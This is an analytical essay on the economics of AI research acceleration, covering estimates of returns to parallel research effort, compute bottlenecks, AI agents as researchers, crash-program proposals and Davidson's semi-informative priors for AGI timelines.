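The 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and the 0.5 in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* are both assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also uses 0.5, but in the same 18-month scenario, so it is hardly independent evidence. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include λ in their equation for AI research but leave measuring it to future work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion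 be?*, also assume diminishing returns to parallel labor in their model.

### What the growth figures can tell us

Economists can estimate a related quantity, the return to research, which is λ/(1 − φ) in the Jones equation. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability.

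Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the return to research effort at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year. The efficiency figure comes from measurements of language models published in 2024. The effort figure is partly an assumption, because staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year but no laboratory publishes how it divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI agents.

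Tadepalli collected earlier estimates and added one of his own.

| Field or source | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

These figures don't determine λ, because a return of 1 fits both a λ of 1 with a φ of 0 and a λ of 0.25 with a φ of 0.75. Ten times the effort would make research ten times faster in the first case and 1.8 times faster in the second.

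The growth rates limit how many years a surge can save. If research effort triples every year without a crash program, it grows tenfold in 2.1 years, so a lasting tenfold surge can save at most 2.1 years. The table applies the Jones equation to such a surge.

| Time to the goal without a surge | Years saved if λ = 0.25 | Years saved if λ = 0.5 | Years saved if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
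| 5 years | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

For a goal ten years away, λ hardly matters, because even a low λ brings the saving close to that limit. The surge would save more time if the threefold growth were about to stop, for example because investors ran out of money. But a shortage of electricity or chips could stop both the growth and the surge.

*Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a forum discussion of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, found a similarly small effect. One participant replied that lowering the parallelization exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 added two years on the model's aggressive settings and three on his preferred ones, rather than five.

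Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to measure directly how much added effort speeds up progress. A laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Like Mansfield's interviews about product innovations, this survey would rely on managers' guesses.

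### Do extra researchers have to wait for chips?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so they need chips as well as time. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. If every new researcher needs a share of the chips, hiring alone will soon stop helping.

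Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu combine research computing power K and labor L into a single amount of research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power. If σ is above 1, more labor can largely make up for a lack of chips. If σ is below 1, effort has an upper limit however many people the laboratory hires. The table assumes equal weights and starts with one unit of each input.

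| σ | Effort with 10 times the labor and the same chips | Effort with 100 times the labor | Speed of research with 10 times the labor, if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| 0 | the same | the same | the same |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and reasoned that a laboratory that keeps its costs down will use more chips per employee when relative pay rises.

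This test gives different results for two models. In the first, researchers need computing power of any kind, and σ is 2.58. In the second, they need experiments nearly as large as the newest models, and σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

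The models disagree because computing became much cheaper relative to pay while the newest AI models grew. Laboratories bought far more computing power per employee, which looks like replacing people with chips. But if useful experiments must grow with the newest AI models, the price of an experiment rose faster than pay. Laboratories still did not shift their spending toward people, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

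Both models rest on weak data, with only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu concede that a changing one could badly distort the second model. The first model's main result also depends on how they calculated computing prices. With a different method, σ fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

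Other evidence gives some support to each side. According to a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better methods cut the computing power needed for the early phase of training 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements seem to work only at large scale, so a laboratory that tested only small models might miss them. The appendix of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation, that researchers had good reason to look for methods that suited large models because their companies were training ever larger ones.

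In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on computing power mixed. They note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments and might get better at it. The true σ could therefore lie well between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, and could change as researchers improve.

The time that training runs take can also limit research, even when chips are plentiful. Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more. If a company needs a year to produce a new generation of models, and three months of that is a training run that can't be shortened, unlimited effort on everything else would make the process at most four times faster. Companies can avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible this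 way.

### AI agents as extra researchers

Since 2025, AI companies have added a lot of research labor without hiring many people. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, when the company had its roughly 30,000 agents at work.

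Producing more code does not necessarily speed up research by the same factor. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. So if Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, as METR estimates, AI must also have helped with the other 74% of the work, or causes other than AI labor must have contributed.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning, Amdahl's law, to work that people do with AI. The serial share is the part of a task new enough to need human thought. If that part is a fifth of the work, no number of agents can make the task go more than five times faster. The paper tests its conclusions only in simulations. The share may be shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64%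 of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

Agents can also add labor by working faster, which could speed up research more than adding agents would. With a λ of 0.4, fifty times as many agents would make research only 4.8 times as fast. Fifty agents may test the same idea or wait for one another's results. One agent that thinks fifty times faster avoids both problems, so it could make research almost fifty times as fast, except where it had to wait for experiments. A λ estimated from human teams may therefore be too low for AI.

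Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research needs tools for dividing work and combining the results as well as researchers, and that the scarcer of the two limits progress. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project, are one such tool. λ could therefore rise as the tools improve. If they improve too slowly, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

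AI agents added a lot of labor quickly, so comparing the size of that increase with the change in pace gives a very rough estimate of λ. METR guessed that AI use caused about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, which would mean AI raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The other figures come from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure of the extra labor | Increase | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times | 0.85 at 2 times, above 1 at 1.4 times |
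| Anthropic staff's own estimate | 4 times | 0.42 |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times | 0.28 |

The table isn't enough to determine λ, because its three measures cover different people and periods. Lines of code probably overstate the extra labor, since AI can easily write long programs, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Both errors would make the true λ higher than the table's last two figures. METR's estimate of the speed-up itself is also uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times.

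Agents also need chips, unlike human researchers, so a company that adds agents may have to cut back on experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but its current size can't be worked out from the growth alone.

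### Could the surge sustain itself?

AI agents could in principle improve the next generation of agents, which would then do more research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would keep accelerating progress without more staff or chips only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% a point, well short of 15%.

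The 15% threshold assumes a return to research of 1, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the return to about 2.1 and cut the threshold to about 7%. A fourfold gain in productivity would then be enough, but a twofold gain, about 4% a point, would still fall short. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

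Tadepalli sets two conditions: AI must take over new kinds of research tasks quickly enough, and it must need less and less computing power for the tasks it can already do. When he varied the inputs within the range of published estimates, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. The biggest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, and he calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

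### Starting late or holding back

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows what an exponent of 0.5 would mean for a company that slows down, perhaps to spend more on safety research. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, the company's computing power doubles every six months, and half of it goes to research on more capable AI.

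A company that starts a year late has four times the computing power its rival had at the same stage. It can therefore follow the rival's path, a year behind, by using an eighth of its own computing power for research where the rival used half. This holds whatever the exponent is, because the company does the same amount of research as its rival at every stage.

The exponent matters if the company tries to catch up or keeps its research small. The table uses the paper's equations to calculate the month in which the company would reach the end point. Only the row for an exponent of 0.5 is the paper's own scenario. In the last column, the company cuts its research share from 50% to 7.7% for the whole period.

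| Exponent | A 12-month pause at the start, then the usual share | Research cut to 7.7% throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 30 | Month 18 |
| 0.25 | Month 25.6 | Month 25.5 |
| 0.5 | Month 23.2 | Month 30 |
| 0.75 | Month 21.8 | Month 32.2 |
| 1 | Month 20.8 | Month 33.2 |

With a higher exponent, a pause causes less delay and a lasting cut causes more. At 0.5, a company that pauses for a year finishes about five months late, because it returns with four times the computing power. A rule that pauses AI research for a year would therefore delay the end point by much less than a year, unless it also limited the growth of computing power.

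The model has no serial steps, so the company would catch up more slowly than the table shows if it had to make up a year's worth of long training runs one after another. The model also assumes that computing power keeps growing during the pause, but investors might pay for fewer chips if the company had stopped improving its AI models.

### Proposals for a government crash program

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much computing power such a program could gather. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $122 billion a year, and matching NASA's share during Apollo would cost $244 billion.

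Spending at the higher rate for three years could pay for a training run of about 10^29 operations. A second estimate, which pooled the AI chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway, gave a run about three times as large. Berg and Ho's final estimate was 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. A run of that size would use about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and about 500 times that of the largest model when they wrote. It would come about two years ahead of the trend.

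The run would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could find the power by bringing forward planned gas plants and using its legal authority to put the project ahead of other customers, as Groves did with his AAA priority.

Most of the gain would come from pooling chips rather than from extra money, since companies were already on course to spend about as much as Apollo cost. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring training runs forward by about a year. This fits with training compute growing about fivefold a year. If the exponent on computing power is 0.5, pooling would also make research a little over twice as fast. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, four times the computing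 power from the start would cut the 18 months to about 11.

A single project might also waste less effort, because the companies would no longer repeat one another's experiments in secret. But it would probably pursue fewer approaches, and its researchers could all make the same mistake. When its plutonium gun failed, the Manhattan Project could recover because it had kept working on a backup design.

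AGI may also require more than training compute. Berg and Ho warn that a much larger run would need smaller test runs first, which take time, and that this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than OpenAI expected. They add that a government might launch such a program only in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, which could cut off the chip supply.

Levin and Maas argue that the right time for a crash program depends on the problem's "surface area", meaning how many separate pieces researchers can work on at once. An atomic bomb program begun in 1932 would have had too few pieces, but by 1942 there were enough for money to speed up the work a great deal. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached this point. They added that it might already have done so, or might never do so, because AGI could come from one sudden discovery that costs little to apply.

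Levin and Maas judged that AI was not ready for a crash program because hardly any leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan and none had raised billions of dollars a year. The second point is no longer true. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are investing more, as a share of GDP, than the Manhattan Project and Apollo did combined. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, investors must now think the goal is close. But investors can be wrong, as DARPA was about machine intelligence in the 1980s, and many of them would profit from better AI even if it fell well short of AGI.

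The spending has also made their idea of a crash program, with at least ten times the resources of existing projects, hard to carry out. Today's spending is already above 0.8% of GDP if Chan and colleagues are comparing it with the two programs' peak years. Ten times that would be more than 8% of GDP, far more than the United States has ever spent on one technical goal.

Levin and Maas cite critics of the Manhattan Project comparison, who pointed out that AI research was open while the bomb was secret, and that the science behind AGI was less mature than nuclear physics was in 1942. Levin and Maas replied that both differences might disappear. The first has partly disappeared, since companies now keep more of their methods secret. Researchers also have no single test that would show they had built AGI, whereas a bomb either explodes or doesn't.

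Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending from 2025, so the chance to gain two years by the end of 2027 has mostly passed. An earlier Epoch AI report estimated that companies could reach a similar scale by about 2030 without a government project. If a government pooled the companies' chips now, the one-year gain would move that date to about 2029.

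## Counting years or counting effort when estimating the chance of AGI

Berg and Ho estimated when a much larger training run could happen, but not whether it would produce AGI. Nobody knows how much work AGI will take, so estimating its probability requires some way to learn from the decades of research that have not produced it. Tom Davidson proposed one in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and lowers his estimate of that chance after every failure. The result depends on whether a trial is a year or a given amount of extra effort. If it is a year, a surge in spending has no effect on the forecast.

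### How failures lower the estimate

Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a puzzle about sunrises. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen on N days in a row should put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Most people date AI research to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

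But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson replaced the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, the chance of success assigned to the first trial before any failure. If it is 1/N, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

The number v, which he calls "virtual successes", sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Suppose that estimate is 1/100. Fifty failures lower it to 1/150 if v is 1, to 1/600 if v is 0.1 and only to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson finds the update at v = 1 the most reasonable. With that value, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

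m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's central estimate for N is 300. With 64 failed years and 16 to come, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Without any failures it would have been 16/(299 + 16), or 5.1%. The 64 years of failure lowered the chance by less than one percentage point, so the forecast is low mostly because of the starting estimate. Davidson concludes that failure so far can't justify a very low forecast. Someone who puts the chance at 1% must also believe that in 1956 it was reasonable to expect AGI to take many centuries.

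### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson took the first-trial probability from four comparisons, all of which he considers fairly weak.

| Comparison | Implied first-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most relevant |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat relevant |
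| Other transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or the method would predict too many breakthroughs | Weak |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least relevant |

For the top row he lists 11 successful technologies, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he cautiously assumes only a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. He thinks a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives an 8.9% chance by 2036, and 1/1000 gives 1.5%. Epoch AI's summary puts his best guess for the first trial at 4%, which looks like a mistake, since that would make the chance by 2036 about 15% even when counting calendar years.

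The starting date matters less. If serious work on AGI began only in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, the estimate rises to 4.8%. One could also start the count in 5000 BC, since people have arguably tried to automate their work since ancient times. Technology advanced far more slowly then, so Davidson weights each year by the pace of technological progress. All the years before 1956 then amount to about 139 modern ones, and the estimate is 3.1%. Counting every year equally would cut it to 0.2%.

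### Counting researchers and chips

A calendar year counts as one trial whether a hundred people or a hundred thousand worked on AI. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years, the total years of work researchers have done on AI so far.

Davidson counts percentage increases in research effort as trials because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will need. If each researcher-year were a trial, a field growing by 11% a year would always have done about a tenth of its total work in the latest year. The estimated chance of AGI in the coming year would then settle near 10% and stay there even after a thousand years of failure, which he considers unreasonable.

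To keep the new definition consistent with the old one, he assumes that 1/300 a year is right for a field that grows at a typical rate. The number of researchers in the United States, adjusted for pay, grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. For AI he uses 11%, the growth rate of peer-reviewed papers over about 20 years, so trials come 11/4.3 = 2.56 times as fast in AI as in a typical field. The 64 failed years count as 164 trials and the 16 years to come as 41, so the chance by 2036 is 41/(299 + 164 + 41), or about 8%. The chance rises by less than a factor of 2.56 because the faster rate adds past failures as well as future trials.

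The two growth rates are uncertain. Other measures of AI research suggested growth of 3% to 21% a year, and the estimate ranges from 3.2% to 11% over that range. If a typical field grows by 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, the central estimate falls from 8% to 5.1%.

Davidson's other measure of effort is training compute. Here a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to train an AI system. To compare compute with research, he used an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for an image recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Cumulative research roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. He counts from $1 of computing in 1956 to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost about $4.6 million to train. He also assumes that computing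 becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036.

The table converts each count into typical years' worth of trials and applies the formula above. The results are within about a percentage point of Davidson's own.

| What counts as a trial | Trials by the end of 2020 | Trials from 2021 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 1% more cumulative researcher-years | 164 | 41 | 8% |
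| 1% more training compute, if the largest run costs $100 million by 2036 | 190 | 36 | 7% |
| 1% more training compute, if it costs $100 billion | 190 | 68 | 12% |

Davidson's published figure for compute, 15%, is higher because he averaged this method with three others based on biology. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, which he puts at about 10^24 operations. Another assumes a 50% chance by the time a run matches all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. He calls these hypotheses highly speculative. The evolution-based methods give the highest figures, partly because they start counting only when runs reach 10^21 operations, which leaves few failures to lower the estimate.

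His overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%. It gives equal weight to years, researchers and compute, and starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Allowing for that possibility lowers the forecast only a little. When counting calendar years, starting with a 20% chance instead reduces the forecast from 4.2% to 3.2%.

### The estimate at the end of 2026

These estimates all date from 2021. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, there will be 70 failed years and ten left, and the calendar-year estimate for 2036 will be 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%. Most of the drop from 4.2% comes from having six fewer years left, since the chance over the 16 years to 2042 would still be 4.2%.

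Estimates based on effort need new data. Davidson's low-spending case implies that training compute would be about 2,200 times GPT-3's by 2036, but Globaia's figures already show a more than 10,000-fold rise since 2020. If compute grows 10,000-fold again by 2036, the method in the table gives a 7% to 8% chance of AGI, almost three times the calendar-year estimate.

### Whether diminishing returns matter

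Davidson derives his trials from the Jones equation with the effort exponent λ set to 1, and says in a footnote that a lower exponent would not change any of the results in that part of his work. He is right, because those results assume steady growth, but λ does affect the researcher-year estimate during a surge. The following derivation, which is not Davidson's, extends his method to that case.

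With λ included, the equation for L researchers is Ȧ = δL^λ A^φ. Let S be effective effort, the sum over time of L^λ. If φ is below 1, solving the equation makes the level of technology A proportional to S^(1/(1−φ)). Each 1% increase in S then raises A by the same percentage. Davidson assumes that equal percentage increases in A are equally likely to produce AGI, so a trial becomes a 1% increase in S, and

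trials per year = 100 × L^λ / S

If L has long grown at a steady rate g, then S equals L^λ/(λg) and there are 100λg trials per year. Halving λ halves the number of trials per year both in AI and in the typical field that Davidson uses to set the first-trial probability. The ratio of AI's trials per year to the typical field's is therefore (λ × 11%)/(λ × 4.3%), which is 2.56 for any λ.

This cancellation requires λ to be the same in AI as in a typical field. If λ were 0.5 in AI and 0.75 in a typical field, trials would come only 1.7 times as fast in AI, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.3% instead of 8%.

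#### A sudden jump

Suppose the number of AI researchers had jumped tenfold at the start of 2021 and then kept growing at 11% a year. L^λ would immediately rise by a factor of 10^λ, but S would not jump because it includes all past effort. Trials would come 10^λ times as fast at first, then slow to their old pace as S caught up. The table gives trials in ordinary years of AI research, where one ordinary year is the number of trials that would have occurred in a year without the jump. The calculations use continuous growth rates.

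| λ | Pace just after the jump | Ordinary years' worth of trials in the first year | In five years | In 16 years | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 2.0 | 9.3 | 26 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.0 | 12.6 | 31 | 15% |
| 1 | 10 times | 7.0 | 19.3 | 35 | 16% |

The exponent λ makes a big difference in the first year and much less over 16 years. In the long run, the jump adds about 21 ordinary years' worth of trials at any λ above zero, which is how long the field would have taken to grow tenfold at 11% a year. A higher λ only brings those trials sooner. By 2036, whether the jump happens matters more than whether λ is 0.3 or 1.

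Crash programs usually end, however. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the number of researchers returns to its old path after five years. By then the field is 7.6 ordinary years ahead, but trials come at two-thirds of the ordinary pace because S is larger and each 1% increase in it takes more work. Ten years later the lead has shrunk to 4.8 years, and ordinary growth eventually erases it.

#### A lasting rise in growth

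A surge can also take the form of faster growth in the number of researchers. If that number starts growing by 20% a year instead of 11%, trials will eventually come 20/11, or 1.8 times, as fast. The new pace sets in more slowly when λ is low, because past effort then makes up most of S for longer. Half of the increase comes within about 5 years if λ is 1 and about 17 years if λ is 0.3. If the change had come at the start of 2021, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 12% with λ at 1 and just under 10% with λ at 0.3.

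Davidson's footnote is therefore a fair approximation for forecasts over several decades but a poor one for the first years of a surge. Published models of AI research mostly assume a λ between 0.5 and 1. Within that range, the jump's effect on the 2036 estimate varies by only about two percentage points.

### When it makes sense to count plain years

Even if extra effort has no effect, so that λ is 0, the method does not return to counting calendar years. L^λ is then always 1, and S is the time that has passed since research began. A trial is a 1% increase in that time, so each year contains fewer trials than the one before. The eleventh year of a field contains almost ten trials, and the sixty-fifth contains about one and a half.

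If we keep Davidson's 25% chance of success in the first 100 years and count from the end of the first year, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is about 1.2%, compared with 4.2% from counting years. Davidson notes the same slowing for a field with a constant number of researchers.

Giving every year the same weight is easiest to justify in a field where research effort grows steadily at the typical rate. Every year then brings the same number of 1% increases in researcher-years, so counting years and counting effort give the same answer. Davidson's calendar-year estimate suits a hypothetical AI field whose research effort grew at the same rate as American research in general.

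Years would also be the right unit if technology improved by the same percentage every year whatever anyone spent. In the Jones equation, this requires both φ = 1 and λ = 0. That combination is hard to believe, although the record of Moore's law can't rule it out.

Serial steps are a weaker reason to count years than they seem. If AGI needed a chain of experiments that each took a fixed time, more money would not help, but the chance of success each year would be zero until researchers had had time to finish the chain and higher after that, rather than constant.

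Davidson gives a more practical reason for counting calendar years. Someone who chose a first-trial probability of 1/300 while already expecting AI research to grow unusually fast should put more weight on calendar years, because counting researchers would include the same growth twice. Davidson tried to avoid this himself. A forecaster may also distrust the extra assumptions needed to count researchers or compute. In either case, a forecast based on calendar years still won't respond to a surge in effort that nobody expected when choosing the first-trial probability.

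### Objections

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's summary on the forum LessWrong accepted a series of trials as a rough model but called the first-trial probability useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial and that its chance of success would not tell us anything about later ones. Davidson partly answers this by choosing the first-trial probability to match a judgment about a longer period, so the length of a trial hardly matters. If the chance of AGI in the first 20 years of research was 10%, for example, the formula gives 6.2% for 2021 to 2036 whether a trial is a year or a month. He also shows that one can drop the idea of trials and state a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will need. But the forecaster still has to choose that distribution, and the evidence for Davidson's choice is thin.

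The formula also gives 1957 a higher chance than any later year, which is unrealistic because AGI surely needed several advances that nobody could have made in a year. Davidson tested this by assuming that AGI consists of separate achievements, all necessary, while keeping the 25% chance of success in the first 100 years. With two achievements, the calendar-year estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred, to 6.9%. The estimate rose because success in the early decades became almost impossible, which left more of the 25% for later decades. When the achievements had to come in order, the yearly chances after 50 years were within a factor of about two of the simple model's.

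These versions assume that we don't know how many achievements remain. If we knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of trying, the chance by 2036 would be only 0.8%, even if each had started with a first-trial probability of one-half. Davidson does not use this in his forecast, because it requires a judgment about how far AI has come. Someone who can name three such unsolved problems has good reason to go far below his estimate if the problems are independent, but little reason if a single advance could solve all three.

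Another worry is that the method would predict too many breakthroughs. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the method should also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson's report handles similar cases by changing the inputs. A goal that people have pursued for centuries has more past failures, one with few researchers gets fewer new trials, and one that experts doubt is possible gets a lower starting chance. At 1/300, ten technologies with AGI's prospects would together produce at most about one success every 30 years, which does not seem absurd.

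Another comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that AGI is closer than the method implies. If the number of people interested in forecasting AGI grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them will live within one doubling time of its arrival. Someone picked at random from this group should therefore expect AGI within about one doubling time, which is six or seven years at 11% growth. But forecasters using the same reasoning in 1980 or 2000 would have wrongly expected AGI within a few years. The result also depends heavily on who counts as part of the group.

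The most serious objection is that counting trials leaves out visible progress. Davidson excluded such evidence on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust, and he suggested some adjustments himself. He thought systems in 2021 were so far from AGI that one might rule it out for the next five years. If we assume no AGI by the end of 2025, his overall estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. But surveys of experts and a compute-based forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra gave higher probabilities than his.

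The evidence he left out has changed a great deal since then. The calendar-year rule counts 2021 to 2026 as six failures, just as it would if AI had made no progress, but METR's time horizons have grown from seconds to many hours since 2019. Although they mostly measure software engineering, they are still good evidence that the chance of AGI by 2036 is higher than the 2.6% that comes from counting failed years.
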